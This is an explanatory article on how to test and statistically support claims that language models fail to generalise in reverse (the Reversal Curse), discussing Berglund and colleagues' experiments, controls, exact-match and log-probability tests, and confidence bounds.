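# How to show that a language model does not generalise in a given direction

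## What it means to say a model never generalises in a direction

A negative generalisation claim is the claim that training a language model on one kind of example does not make it better at another, specified kind. In the best-known case, a model learns a fact from sentences that mention A before B, and is then given B and asked for A. In 2023, three research groups independently found that language models fail at this, and the failure is now called the Reversal Curse.

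*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this failure to generalise with the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space". A model trained on that sentence may learn to answer "Who was Valentina Tereshkova?" But when asked "Who was the first woman to travel to space?", it will not produce her name, and will give her name no higher probability than a random one. A person who had learned the sentence could answer both questions. Berglund and colleagues used GPT-3 and Llama-1, which are now old models, but *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) still found reverse accuracy near zero in Google's Gemma 3 after ordinary training.

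### Weights, prompts and probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. GPT-type models are trained by next-token prediction, which adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability it gives to the token that actually follows at each position in a passage. Such models are called autoregressive because each prediction depends only on the tokens before it. With the Tereshkova sentence, training raises the probability of "first" after "Valentina Tereshkova was the", and of "space" after everything that precedes it. The model doesn't have to predict the name from the description at any position, because the name comes first.

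Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, which is called pretraining. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset. Many reversal experiments use fine-tuning because it takes little compute to add a few dozen or a few thousand new facts this way.

An answer usually has several tokens, so its probability is a product: the probability of the first token given the question, times the probability of the second given the question and the first token, and so on. Researchers mostly work with the natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. For an answer A made of tokens a₁ to aₖ,

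log P(A | question) = log p(a₁ | question) + log p(a₂ | question, a₁) + … + log p(aₖ | question, a₁ … aₖ₋₁).

The unit is the nat, and a difference of 0.7 nats is a factor of two in probability.

A language model can get a fact from training, which stores it in the weights, or from a user's prompt, which puts it in context for that exchange only. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) uses the term "out-of-context reasoning" for cases where a model reaches a conclusion that takes some reasoning, but none of that reasoning appears in its context window, the text it is processing. One example is a model immediately answering who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, without writing out any steps.

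The Reversal Curse occurs only out of context, when a model has learned a fact in training but doesn't have it in the prompt. When Berglund and colleagues put "A is B" into the prompt, GPT-3 models gave the reverse almost without error. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared the two conditions using the same data. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored close to the maximum on reversals with the whole dataset in its prompt, and close to zero after fine-tuning on it. It is therefore too broad to claim that models "cannot reverse facts" without specifying whether the facts were in the prompt or the training data.

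### What counts as a direction

In a trained fact "A is B", A is the source and B is the target. Coda-Forno and colleagues keep these names fixed whichever one a question asks for, which avoids confusion. The forward direction, which the model is trained on, is predicting the target from the source. The reverse direction, which the researchers test but do not train, is predicting the source from the target.

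"B is A" is shorthand for the reverse statement. A reader of the paper correctly objected that "the apple is red" does not imply "red is the apple", so the choice of facts matters. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) specifies that training presents a fact with some relation R between A and B, that the test uses the proper inverse of R, and that a wrong answer counts as a failure to generalise only if the forward fact supports the inverse. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, add that the relation must be one-to-one, so that the reverse question has a single right answer. Unlike "cosmonaut", the description "first woman to travel to space" meets this condition.

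Direction here means the order in which the two names occur in the text, and a relation can be inverted without changing that order. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented family relations. Suppose the text contains "A is the father of B". The question "Who is the son of A?" needs the inverse relation, but A still comes first and B is still the answer. The models could learn to answer such questions well, but their accuracy dropped sharply when the question also swapped the order of the names. A model can therefore learn the inverse relation and still be unable to get from B back to A.

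### The logical form of the claim

Call a setup one combination of a model, a training dataset, a training method and a set of test questions. The claim that models never generalise in reverse then has the form

for every setup c in a class C: P_c(A | question about B) ≤ P_c(A′ | question about B),

where A is the right source, A′ is a wrong source drawn at random from the same dataset, and both probabilities are averages over many facts. Berglund and colleagues define the Reversal Curse by this comparison. They compare with a random name, and there is a good reason not to compare with the model as it was before training: fine-tuning on a list of names can make all of those names likelier in any answer, the right one included, without linking any of them to its description.

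The condition is strict. If the right answer's probability rose from one in a million to one in a thousand while the wrong names' probabilities stayed the same, the inequality would fail, even though the model would still almost never output the right answer.

Since the claim covers every setup in the class, a single setup that succeeds refutes it. The success has to be systematic, because a model choosing between two names with no information would favour the right one about half the time. But no number of failed setups proves the claim as long as some remain untried. If someone drew 60 setups at random from a well-defined class and all 60 failed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of setups that succeed would still be about 5%. In practice, researchers try the setups they can think of and have the resources to run, rather than drawing them at random.

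Berglund and colleagues set out to prove a negative result, and they acknowledge that doing so rigorously is difficult because "there could always be a setting in which models avoid the Reversal Curse" that their experiments had missed. Their abstract, unlike their title, hedges by saying that a model trained on "A is B" will not *automatically* generalise to "B is A".

### Four scopes

How strongly a series of failures supports the claim depends on the class C. People make four versions of this claim, often under the same name, so it helps to number them.

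1. *These models on these data.* The models that the researchers trained fail in reverse on the facts that the researchers trained them on.
2. *Ordinary next-token training on forward facts alone.* Models of roughly the sizes tried so far fail in reverse whenever they learn by next-token prediction and the two ends of a tested fact occur in the training text only in forward statements of that fact. Other facts may appear in both orders.
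3. *The same at any model size.* This is scope 2 with no limit on size, so it includes models that nobody has built.
4. *Any autoregressive model, however its data are arranged.* The failure persists whatever else the training text contains, short of the reverse statement itself.

Without the exception in scope 4, the claim would be trivially false. A model trained on "The first woman to travel to space was Valentina Tereshkova" can learn to complete that sentence, and description-first is the forward order for that sentence.

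An experiment could test Scope 1. It would take a model that had no training data about Tereshkova, fine-tune it on the sentence, ask for the first woman in space in many wordings, and repeat this with other facts and random seeds. No such model exists for a fact this famous, so experimenters use invented people. The models and facts are finite in number, so the remaining doubt is mostly statistical, except that there is no limit to how the questions could be worded. Berglund, Tong and colleagues noted in their introduction on the forum LessWrong that GPT-4 could sometimes identify the son of Tom Cruise's mother if the prompt was changed.

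In scope 2, the claim must hold not just for the Tereshkova sentence but for sentences about any astronaut, composer or king, repeated any number of times and trained at any learning rate. Trials can only sample these cases. Extending the claim to the rest requires a reason why training on forward sentences doesn't affect the reverse answer. An obvious candidate is that this training never requires the model to predict the source from the target.

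The condition on the data is also harder to meet than it looks. Evans, a co-author, pointed out in the LessWrong discussion that a text of the form "A is B. A is also C" already contains both orders, because A appears again after B. Any biography that mentions Tereshkova's flight and then names her again also contains both orders. Forward-only data are probably rare in pretraining for anyone even slightly well known, though they are easy to make in a laboratory.

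To get from scope 2 to scope 3, someone would train models of increasing size on the sentence and argue that the trend continues beyond the largest model anyone can afford to train, where there are no measurements.

Establishing scope 4 would take something close to a proof, because it also covers datasets with more articles about Tereshkova's career, or with odd additions such as "The name of Valentina Tereshkova is Valentina Tereshkova". Ma and colleagues report that adding sentences like this one brought reversal to about 50% in a small pretrained model. If that result holds up, scope 4 is false. The result would not refute scope 2, because the added sentences mention the people in the tested facts outside any forward statement.

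One of the paper's co-authors made a similar distinction on LessWrong in 2023. A commenter had asked why the team did not train on reversed text. The co-author agreed that this would likely work, but explained that the team had been looking for counterexamples, meaning setups where a model infers the reverse without having seen any document in which B comes before A. That search bears directly on scope 2, and a success with unusual data would bear on scope 4. Later writers have not always distinguished the two scopes. Evans's 2026 primer still lists the result as a "fundamental limitation" of autoregressive models, which is scope 4 language, and Ma and colleagues describe much of the earlier research as taking the same view.

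### Three readings of a failed test

Suppose a fine-tuned model gives a wrong name when asked for the first woman in space. The simplest explanation is that it never learned the forward fact. Fine-tuning can fail because of too few repetitions or a wrong learning rate, and a model that has not learned "A is B" has nothing to reverse. Experimenters can check for this with a positive control, a test that the model should pass if it learned the training facts. Zhu and colleagues treat questions about the memorised facts as a prerequisite, because failure there would confound all later results. Lampinen and colleagues use rephrasings that keep the original order, and Berglund and colleagues ask their questions in both directions.

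It is harder to rule out that the model inferred the reverse fact but does not state it when asked. Berglund and colleagues point out that language models learn to predict what people would write, not what is true, so a model that had inferred "B is A" might still not produce it. One LessWrong commenter argued that if 20,000 people say that A is B and none says that B is A, a good imitator of people might conclude that it should avoid the second sentence. Another commenter disagreed, since a model that imitates someone who knows that A is B should imitate someone who can answer such an easy question. Neither argument settles much without a different kind of test.

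In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) recognised that failure on open questions could mean either that a model had not generalised or that it could not express what it had learned. They therefore gave their fine-tuned models multiple-choice questions with the right name among four options. Models trained on name-first sentences picked the right name far more often than chance, though they could hardly ever produce it unaided. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had grasped the link but could not recall it backwards. The result is suggestive, but they concede in a footnote that a bare association between a name and a description that occurred together in training would also help with multiple choice. They argue that such an association cannot fully explain the result, because models trained on description-first sentences did no better than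 guessing on the same kind of test.

Most people who call the Reversal Curse a failure of logic mean the remaining reading, that the model did not infer the fact. Berglund and colleagues also describe it this way, but they call the description a simplification and say that nobody can test directly whether a model has made the deduction. They instead make a claim about prediction. In ordinary text, a description-first sentence is more likely to occur if its name-first counterpart occurs, because people vary their word order. A model that had learned this regularity would give the reverse statement a higher probability after training on the forward one, whether or not it had deduced anything. This version of the negative claim does not depend on whether the model made the deduction, but it still depends on the model having learned the forward fact.

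## Training on one direction and testing the other

To test whether a model can reverse a fact, an experimenter has to know that the training data stated the fact in only one order. Experimenters can rarely check this for facts from pretraining, because the training text is enormous and companies seldom publish it. Berglund and colleagues therefore invented facts, fine-tuned models on them, and asked about each fact in both directions (Experiment 1). They also tested models on facts about real celebrities (Experiment 2) and on instructions (Experiment 3).

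### Experiment 1: invented celebrities

Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 generate names and descriptions of fictitious people, and intended each description to fit only one person. They divided the resulting facts at random into three groups of 30:

- Name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'".
- Description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne".
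- Both orders, with the name first in some documents and the description first in others.

The training data contained 30 paraphrases of each fact, or 30 in each order for facts in the both-orders group. A paraphrase could add adjectives or change the sentence structure, but it always kept the original order. This gave 900 + 900 + 1,800 = 3,600 training documents, each a short sentence about one person.

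For the test, the researchers prepared 10 prompts for each fact, none of them used in training. Some were questions, and others were sentence openings for the model to continue. The fine-tuned GPT-3 models generated answers at temperature zero, so they always output the most probable next token. The researchers then computed exact-match accuracy, the share of prompts for which the output matched the expected answer exactly.

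Inventing the people rules out prior knowledge, since a model can't have read about Daphne Barrington in either order during pretraining. Lampinen and colleagues checked this on the same data by having Gemini 1.5 Flash score the right name against three wrong ones before any fine-tuning. It did about as well as chance.

One LessWrong commenter argued that invented people also pose a problem, because a strong model has learned in pretraining that a name like "Daphne Barrington" belongs to nobody in particular, and fine-tuning has to overcome this. If so, Experiment 1 shows a limit of fine-tuning rather than of the model. Evans replied that he would expect the same result if the facts were included in pretraining. Later evidence supports him. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on facts about abstract entities, so it had no earlier training to overcome, and its reverse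 accuracy was still near zero.

The paraphrases guard against rote learning. A model that has memorised one sentence as a string of tokens might be unable to answer any question about it, in either direction. If the model has seen 30 versions and can handle a new wording, it has learned something more general than a string, so a failure in reverse is stronger evidence that it does not generalise in that direction.

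The both-orders group gives the model a chance to learn that facts in this dataset can appear in either order. Berglund and colleagues expected pretraining to have taught this already, though they thought a model might treat synthetic facts differently. Thirty examples may be too few to teach a general pattern, but Coda-Forno and colleagues used far more in a from-scratch experiment with 1,000 entities and 20 relations. They trained the model on 19,800 facts in both directions and 200 in the forward direction only. With ordinary next-token training, the model still scored near zero on the reverses of those 200.

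The design also gives each invented person a single fact and never mentions two people in the same document, so the model can't reach the answer by another route. When Lampinen and colleagues built a dataset of related facts about categories of animals and objects, fine-tuned models did somewhat better than chance on reversals. They suggest that other facts helped. For example, a model that has to get from "birds include eagles" to "eagles are a type of bird" may benefit from having read that eagles have wings. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, call a reversal "strict" if no such indirect route exists and "non-strict" if one does. They class the celebrity facts as strict reversals.

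The facts also use the verb "is", which works in both directions, so the reverse question doesn't need a different relation word. *Mitigating Reversal Curse in Large Language Models via Semantic-aware Permutation Training* (2024) attributes the failure to the order of the names rather than the relation, as Zhu and colleagues do, but reports one exception. Models whose training sentences mostly used the word "child" did poorly when asked for a mother or father, even in the trained order, because those sentences didn't make clear which parent was which.

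### What the trained-order scores establish

GPT-3-175B, the largest model in the experiment, gave these results:

| Training facts | Asked for the description | Asked for the name |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% (trained order) | 0.0% (reverse) |
| Description first | 0.1% (reverse) | 96.7% (trained order) |

The trained-order scores are the positive control. In each row, the trained-order score shows whether the model learned that group of facts, and in each column it shows whether the model can answer that kind of question. The clearest comparison is in the right-hand column, where the model almost always names the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" and never names the director of "A Journey Through Time". The prompts have the same form and the answers are the same sort of invented name, so the main difference is the order in which the model learned the facts.

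The 50.0% score is a weaker control. Berglund and colleagues attribute the lower result partly to exact-match scoring, because a whole description is harder to match than a name. An answer that called Barrington "the person who directed" the film could be marked wrong, so the score probably understates what the model learned.

Even if the model had learned only half of the name-first facts, that would not explain a score of zero on the reverse prompts. If it could reverse even a tenth of what it had learned, it should have succeeded on about 5% of those prompts, or 15 out of 300 in each run. But its failure to reverse facts it had never learned would not be evidence about generalisation, so the effective sample would shrink from 30 facts to about 15. The low score on the name-first prompts therefore makes it harder to rule out very rare successes and to interpret a failure on any single fact.

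A failure in reverse is weaker evidence when the positive control is lower. When Berglund and colleagues enlarged the dataset, a small GPT-3 model scored only 9.8% on name-first facts in the trained order. They suspect that the greater variety of wordings made exact matches less likely, but the model's 0.0% in reverse is still weak evidence by itself.

The reverse score is also below the 3.3% that a model would get by answering each description with one of the 30 name-first names at random. Gemini 1.5 Flash's near-zero score after fine-tuning was below chance too, which was 25% because Lampinen and colleagues had the model choose among four names. Whatever the description, the model preferred wrong names that it had learned to produce as answers in training. So some of the failure may come from a general tendency to avoid the name-first names. Counting only exact matches doesn't show whether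 the model has no link from the description to the right name or has a weak one that this tendency hides.

Researchers have tried to reduce this handicap. One member of Berglund, Tong and colleagues' team explained on LessWrong that they had trained their models to predict every part of each document, including the name, not just the words after it. The models therefore had some practice in producing the names, though never after the matching description. Chaudhry and colleagues went further with Gemini 2.5 Flash by adding training examples in which the model had to output a random name from the dataset with no description before it, so that every name was a possible answer. They still found that fine-tuning alone did not produce reversal.

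### The same facts in the prompt

GPT-3's success with facts in its prompt provides a second control. In each prompt, Berglund and colleagues gave three worked examples, then stated a fact in one order and asked for it in the other. Accuracy was 100% in both directions at all four model sizes, except that the smallest model, with 350 million parameters, scored 96.67% on description-first facts.

This control rules out several uninteresting explanations for the failure after training. It shows that the model can understand the questions, spell the invented names, and infer the reversed answer from a statement with "is".

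However, the task is easy. The fact is directly above the question and only a few names are in view, so a model can answer by copying the right words. The result is therefore weak evidence that GPT-3 performs a logical deduction. Gemini 1.5 Flash's high score with the whole dataset in its prompt is stronger evidence, because the model had to pick out the right person from all the others. Lampinen and colleagues also noticed in preliminary tests that performance in context fell when they replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words. Experimenters who invent facts should therefore keep them plausible, because strange words could also cause a model to fail.

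### Experiment 3: reversing instructions

In Experiment 3, Berglund and colleagues looked for the same effect in instructions. They wrote 1,100 pairs of questions and answers, such as a question about a favourite childhood book with the answer "Charlotte's Web", and turned them into two datasets of instructions. One dataset put the question first ("Answer this question with this answer"), and the other put the answer first ("Answer with this when you see this question").

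For 1,000 of the pairs, the training data also contained the question followed by its answer, to help the model learn to carry out the instructions. The researchers held back the question-and-answer examples for the remaining 100 pairs and used them as the test. They trained Llama-1 models of three sizes, with five random seeds each. The test prompts were the same for both datasets, so only the order within the instructions differed.

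All the models scored above 80% when the instructions had put the question first, and below 7% when the instructions had put the answer first. The first score is again the positive control, because it shows that the models could learn an instruction from training and follow it later.

Berglund and colleagues do not count the 7% accuracy as reversal, even though it is higher than a model would get by picking trained answers at random. They discount it because the answers are related in meaning to the questions, so a model can sometimes guess correctly by knowing only what sort of answer fits. Asked about a favourite childhood book, for example, it can name a children's book from the training data and occasionally be right. The training runs are consistent with this explanation, since accuracy varied between 0% and 7% without settling at a higher level. The evidence for it would be stronger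 if the guessing rate were measured. One could shuffle the answers among similar questions, train a model on the shuffled instructions, and count how often it still gave the original answer. Experiment 1 largely avoids the problem, because the title of an invented film gives little clue to its director's name.

### Experiment 2: real celebrities

The best-known example of the Reversal Curse comes from Experiment 2, which involved no fine-tuning. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on IMDb. It answered correctly 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they asked it to name a child of each of those parents, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, GPT-4 correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but failed to name him when asked who her son is.

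The 79% is a share of all the parents, whereas the 33% is a share of only those whom GPT-4 had already named correctly. GPT-4's forward score on these pairs is therefore 100%, and the researchers never asked the reverse question about the rest. Selecting pairs this way favours the forward direction. The researchers also tested GPT-3.5 and the Llama-1 models on the same pairs, and all of them did better at naming the parent than the child.

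The more basic reason Berglund and colleagues call the experiment tentative is that they did not know what text the models had been trained on. They suspect, plausibly, that the parent is named before the celebrity less often than after. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that the problem persists even with trillions of training tokens because of Zipf's law, by which a few words and names occur very often and most occur rarely. A film star's mother may appear in only a few sentences, nearly all from articles about the star, but nobody had counted such sentences for these 1,573 pairs.

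#### How a model can fail for other reasons

A model may answer wrongly about a real parent for reasons other than a failure of reversal. Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals, so they included the Llama-1 models, which had not had such training. Their prompt also contained an example in which the correct reply was "I don't know", which may have encouraged models to reply that way when a name was obscure.

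A model can fail a reversed question because of the name in it. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that sources refer to Tom Cruise's mother by several names, so a model might know a lot about her without connecting it to "Mary Lee Pfeiffer". Berglund, Tong and colleagues agreed that the example was badly chosen. Many names also belong to more than one person, and it is easier to guess which Tom Cruise a question refers to than which Mary Lee Pfeiffer.

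A model can be marked wrong for a true answer. The prompt asked for any child of the parent, but only the celebrity counted as correct, so naming a brother or sister was scored as an error. Berglund and colleagues tried to allow for this by asking ten times and accepting a single correct reply. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) criticises this scoring and uses a rebuilt dataset that lists all the children of each parent. Ten attempts also give a model more chances to succeed by luck, so the original rule can make the score too low or too high.

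#### How a model can succeed without reversing anything

When the training data is unknown, a model can also pass the test without reversing anything. Most simply, it may have read the fact in the order that the test assumes it hasn't seen. An interview with a celebrity's mother, for example, may well introduce her before it mentions her child, and a model trained on that interview needs no reversal to name the child when given the mother.

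A shared surname can also help a model. Given a parent called Lawrence, it can try famous people called Lawrence. The prompt for the Llama-1 models included Karen Lawrence and her daughter Jennifer among its examples, which could have suggested this strategy. In their LessWrong post, Berglund, Tong and colleagues recommend testing less famous celebrities whose surnames differ from their parents', such as the actor Gabriel Macht. The comments also include instructions to ask the reverse question in a separate conversation and never mention the child's name in it. Otherwise the fact is in the prompt, and models can easily reverse facts given there.

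Publishing a test question can also spoil it for testing later models. Zero To Mastery's *Exercise*, a page from an online course, explains that people discussed the Tom Cruise example so widely after its publication that newer models were probably trained on text naming Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The page gives no measurements, but the problem applies to any published example. A current model's correct answer to the question of who Pfeiffer's son is is therefore not evidence against the Reversal Curse.

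One of these errors pushes the 33% up and the other pushes it down, both by unknown amounts, so the figure can't be used to estimate how often GPT-4 reverses facts. One remedy would be to use models whose pretraining data are public. Berglund and colleagues suggest searching the data of two such models, GPT-J and Bloom, for facts that occur in only one direction. An experimenter could then test real facts with some knowledge of what was in the model's training data.

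### Conditions for a test of direction

An experiment has to meet the conditions below to support a claim that a model does not generalise. The last column shows why Experiment 2 can illustrate the Reversal Curse but not establish it.

| Condition | Control that meets it | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no earlier knowledge of the facts | Invented people, and a test of the model before fine-tuning | Not met |
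| The model has read each tested fact in one order only | Training sentences and paraphrases that all keep that order | Unknown |
| No other clue leads to the answer | One isolated fact per person, with unrelated names and descriptions | Not met where surnames match |
| The model has learned the fact, not one sentence | Many paraphrases, with new wordings in the trained order as a positive control | Met for GPT-4, which had named each parent |
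| The model can handle the reverse question | The same kind of question about facts trained in the other order, and the same fact in the prompt | Partly met by worked examples in the prompt |
| The model has had a chance to learn that order can vary | Other facts that appear in both orders | Probably met in pretraining |
| The model can produce the answer at all | Training on the names without their descriptions, as Chaudhry and colleagues did | Probably met, since the answers are famous names |
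| Only one answer is correct | Descriptions that fit one person | Not met where the celebrity has siblings |

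## Comparing the likelihood of the right answer with that of a wrong one

Exact-match accuracy counts a correct answer only if the model outputs it. A correct name that is almost as likely as the model's output therefore scores the same as one with almost no probability.

A model can still score zero after the right answer has become much more likely. In most of Berglund and colleagues' runs, GPT-3 gave the right name an average log-probability of about −10.6 after a prompt containing the description, which is a probability of about one in 40,000. If that name became a thousand times more likely, its probability would still be only about one in 40, and the model would normally output something else.

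Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to make scores less noisy, partly because it can change what the score measures. In one of his examples, a model's probabilities of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between one third and 1, so the average is two thirds. Temperature zero rounds every probability above one half up to 1 and every other one down to 0, which raises the score to three quarters. In a reversal test, the same rounding lowers the score because it turns many small probabilities into zeros. Miller recommends scoring the probabilities themselves where researchers have access to them.

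### What zero successes can rule out

A 0% success rate counted from outputs comes from a limited number of trials. If a model would succeed on a share p of all prompts like those in the test, the chance that it fails on all n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. So after n failures in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

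The 300 reverse prompts for the name-first facts in Experiment 1 would give an upper bound of 1% if they were independent. But there were 10 prompts about each of 30 facts, and a model with no link from "A Journey Through Time" to Daphne Barrington will probably fail all ten prompts about her. If the ten prompts about each fact always succeed or fail together, the experiment has only 30 independent trials, and the bound is 10%. This bound is also more relevant to a claim about facts. It means the results are compatible with a model that can reverse up to one fact in ten.

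GPT-3-175B scored 50.0% in the trained order, so it may have learned only 15 of the 30 facts. In that case, an exact calculation would give a bound of 18%. Berglund and colleagues' larger dataset had 100 facts in each group, which lowers the bound to 3%, but they used it for only one run of the smallest model.

Medical researchers face the same problem when a study reports no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how many patients the researchers studied and how thoroughly they looked for harm. The rule of three accounts only for the number of trials and can't correct for a test that misses small changes, so Berglund and colleagues ran a second, more sensitive test.

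### The log-probability test

For each name-first fact, the researchers gave the fine-tuned model 10 new prompts containing the description. They recorded the log-probability of the right name and of a wrong name chosen at random from the fine-tuning set, and averaged each over the 10 prompts. The result for one fact is the difference

d = average of log P(right name | description) − average of log P(wrong name | description).

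If d is zero, the two names are equally likely. If it is 0.7, the right name is twice as likely, and if it is −0.7, half as likely. Each training run gives 30 values of d, one for each fact. Berglund and colleagues trained four sizes of GPT-3 with three random seeds each, for a total of 12 runs, and applied two statistical tests to each run.

The paired t-test checks whether the average of d differs from zero. It divides the average by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the 30 values divided by √30. The p-value is the probability of getting a ratio at least this far from zero, in either direction, if the true average were zero.

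The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test ignores the pairing and compares the two whole distributions. At each log-probability, it computes the share of right names and the share of wrong names that score below that value, then finds the largest gap between the two shares. It can therefore detect a difference in spread or shape even when the averages are equal.

The first six columns below are Berglund and colleagues' results, with the difference calculated from their averages. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures and do not appear in their paper.

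| Model | Right name | Wrong name | Difference | p, t-test | p, K–S test | Standard error | Upper limit: right name likelier by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350M | −10.69 | −10.54 | −0.15 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 2.4 |
| 350M | −10.71 | −10.28 | −0.43 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 2.2 |
| 350M | −11.12 | −10.15 | −0.97 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| 1.3B | −10.31 | −9.32 | −0.99 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 1.3 |
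| 1.3B | −9.93 | −9.65 | −0.28 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 2.4 |
| 1.3B | −11.43 | −10.98 | −0.45 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 2.0 |
| 6.7B | −10.41 | −9.61 | −0.80 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 1.8 |
| 6.7B | −10.56 | −10.00 | −0.56 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 1.8 |
| 6.7B | −10.20 | −9.26 | −0.94 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 1.1 |
| 175B | −10.47 | −10.28 | −0.19 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 4.1 |
| 175B | −19.49 | −18.79 | −0.70 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 1.58 | 12 |
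| 175B | −10.87 | −11.15 | +0.28 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 4.2 |

No p-value is below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. Berglund and colleagues conclude that there is no detectable difference between the likelihood of the right name and that of a random one. They ran this test only on the name-first facts, so it provides no evidence about the opposite case, where the description comes first in the training text and the model has to produce it from the name.

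### What the tests could have missed

A p-value above 0.05 does not show that two quantities are equal. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains that a real effect can also produce such a p-value when the sample is too small or too variable to reveal it. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them based that claim on a non-significant result.

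Berglund and colleagues avoid this mistake by writing "no detectable difference". But one of the team wrote, in the comments on Berglund, Tong and colleagues' LessWrong post *LLMs trained on “A is B” fail to learn “B is A”*, that learning "A is B" doesn't increase the reverse probability "at all". An experiment with 30 facts can't establish that. How large an increase it could have missed depends on the standard error. The paper doesn't report this, but readers can calculate it from the average difference and the p-value.

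In the third run of the 1.3B model, the average difference over 30 facts was −0.45 nats, with a p-value of 0.43. That p-value corresponds to a ratio of 0.80 between the size of the average difference and its standard error, so the standard error was 0.45 / 0.80 = 0.56 nats. The same calculation gives standard errors between about 0.5 and 0.8 nats for the other runs, except for one run of the 175B model at about 1.6. Because the published figures are rounded, each estimate could be off by up to about 10%.

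Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. By Miller's formula, an experiment has 80% power to detect a difference of about 2.8 standard errors. A typical run here has a standard error of 0.58 nats, so that difference is 1.6 nats, which means the right name is about five times as likely as a wrong one. If fine-tuning had made the right name only twice as likely, a typical run would have found a significant difference about one time in five.

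The confidence intervals are more favourable to the negative claim. For the same 1.3B run, the 95% interval is −0.45 ± 2.05 × 0.56 nats, or −1.6 to +0.7. The data are therefore compatible with the right name being anywhere from one fifth to twice as likely as the wrong one. The last column of the table converts the upper end of each interval into a factor, which is about two or less for half of the runs.

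A run can exclude a twofold increase even if it can reliably detect only a fivefold one. Power describes the test before anyone sees the data, so it has to allow for unlucky samples. The confidence interval starts from the observed difference, which was usually below zero, and this lowers its upper limit.

All three runs of the 175B model, the largest in the experiment and the one with the best-known exact-match results, have upper limits of four or more. These runs provide less evidence about whether a large model forms a weak reverse link than the nine runs of smaller models do.

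An average can also hide a few exceptions. Suppose the model made a complete reverse link for one fact out of 30, so that the right name's probability rose from one in 40,000 to nearly 1. The average of d would rise by only 10.6 / 30 = 0.35 nats, less than one standard error. Exact-match accuracy would detect this, because the model would output the name. If instead three of the 30 names became a thousand times more likely, reaching about one in 40, accuracy would stay at zero and the average of d would rise by 0.7 nats, which the t-test would usually miss. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would probably miss it too. With 30 names on each side, its p-value falls below 0.05 only when the largest gap is at least 11/30, and a change in three names can widen the gap by at most 3/30. A plot of all 30 values of d for each run would help, because three facts with d near 7 might stand out.

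### Why the right name was usually less likely

In 11 of the 12 runs, the right name had a lower average log-probability than the wrong one. The difference averaged about −0.5 nats across all runs, so the right name was typically about 40% less likely. If the runs were independent and each difference were equally likely to be positive or negative, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 160 experiments.

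But the runs aren't independent. They share the same 30 facts, prompts and training settings, and runs with the same model size start from the same pretrained model. Some names are also more likely than others after any prompt, because they are shorter or more common. If the researchers drew one set of wrong names for all the runs, and those names happened to be slightly more common than the right ones, that chance difference would have pushed all 12 results in the same direction.

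A second possible cause is the group the wrong names came from. Fine-tuning covered 90 invented people and taught the models to produce 60 of their names after a description, those in the description-first and both-orders groups. Such training can make a large difference, as it did for Gemini 1.5 Flash in Lampinen and colleagues' test. If Berglund and colleagues drew some of their wrong names from these 60, the comparison was biased against the right name, which always came from the name-first group.

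However, the size of the gap suggests that this effect was small. A model that divided its probability evenly among the 60 practised names would have given each a log-probability of about −4.1, but the wrong names averaged about −10 in most runs. So either few of the wrong names came from the practised groups, or the models gave most of their probability to only a handful of practised names.

Fine-tuning might also make a model avoid the right name in particular. This would be consistent with the negative claim, which is only that the right name is no likelier than a wrong one. But there is no obvious reason why next-token training on name-first sentences would have this effect, and the other two explanations are simpler.

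The cause matters for the upper limits in the table. If unfair wrong names account for the whole −0.5 nats, a fair comparison would raise every difference by 0.5 nats, and an upper limit of two would become a little over three.

### Choosing what to compare with

A log-probability means little without a comparison. In one of the 175B runs, the right names had an average log-probability of −19.49, making them thousands of times less likely than in the other two runs of that model. The log-probability of the wrong names was lower by almost as much. A researcher who looked only at the right names might have concluded that this model had learned to avoid them, when it had become less likely to give either kind of name.

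#### Wrong answers from the same dataset

Berglund and colleagues keep the description the same and change the name. Taking the wrong name from the same dataset controls for the general effect of training on a list of names, if it appeared as often as the right name and in the same position. For a name-first fact, the wrong name should therefore come from the other 29 name-first people.

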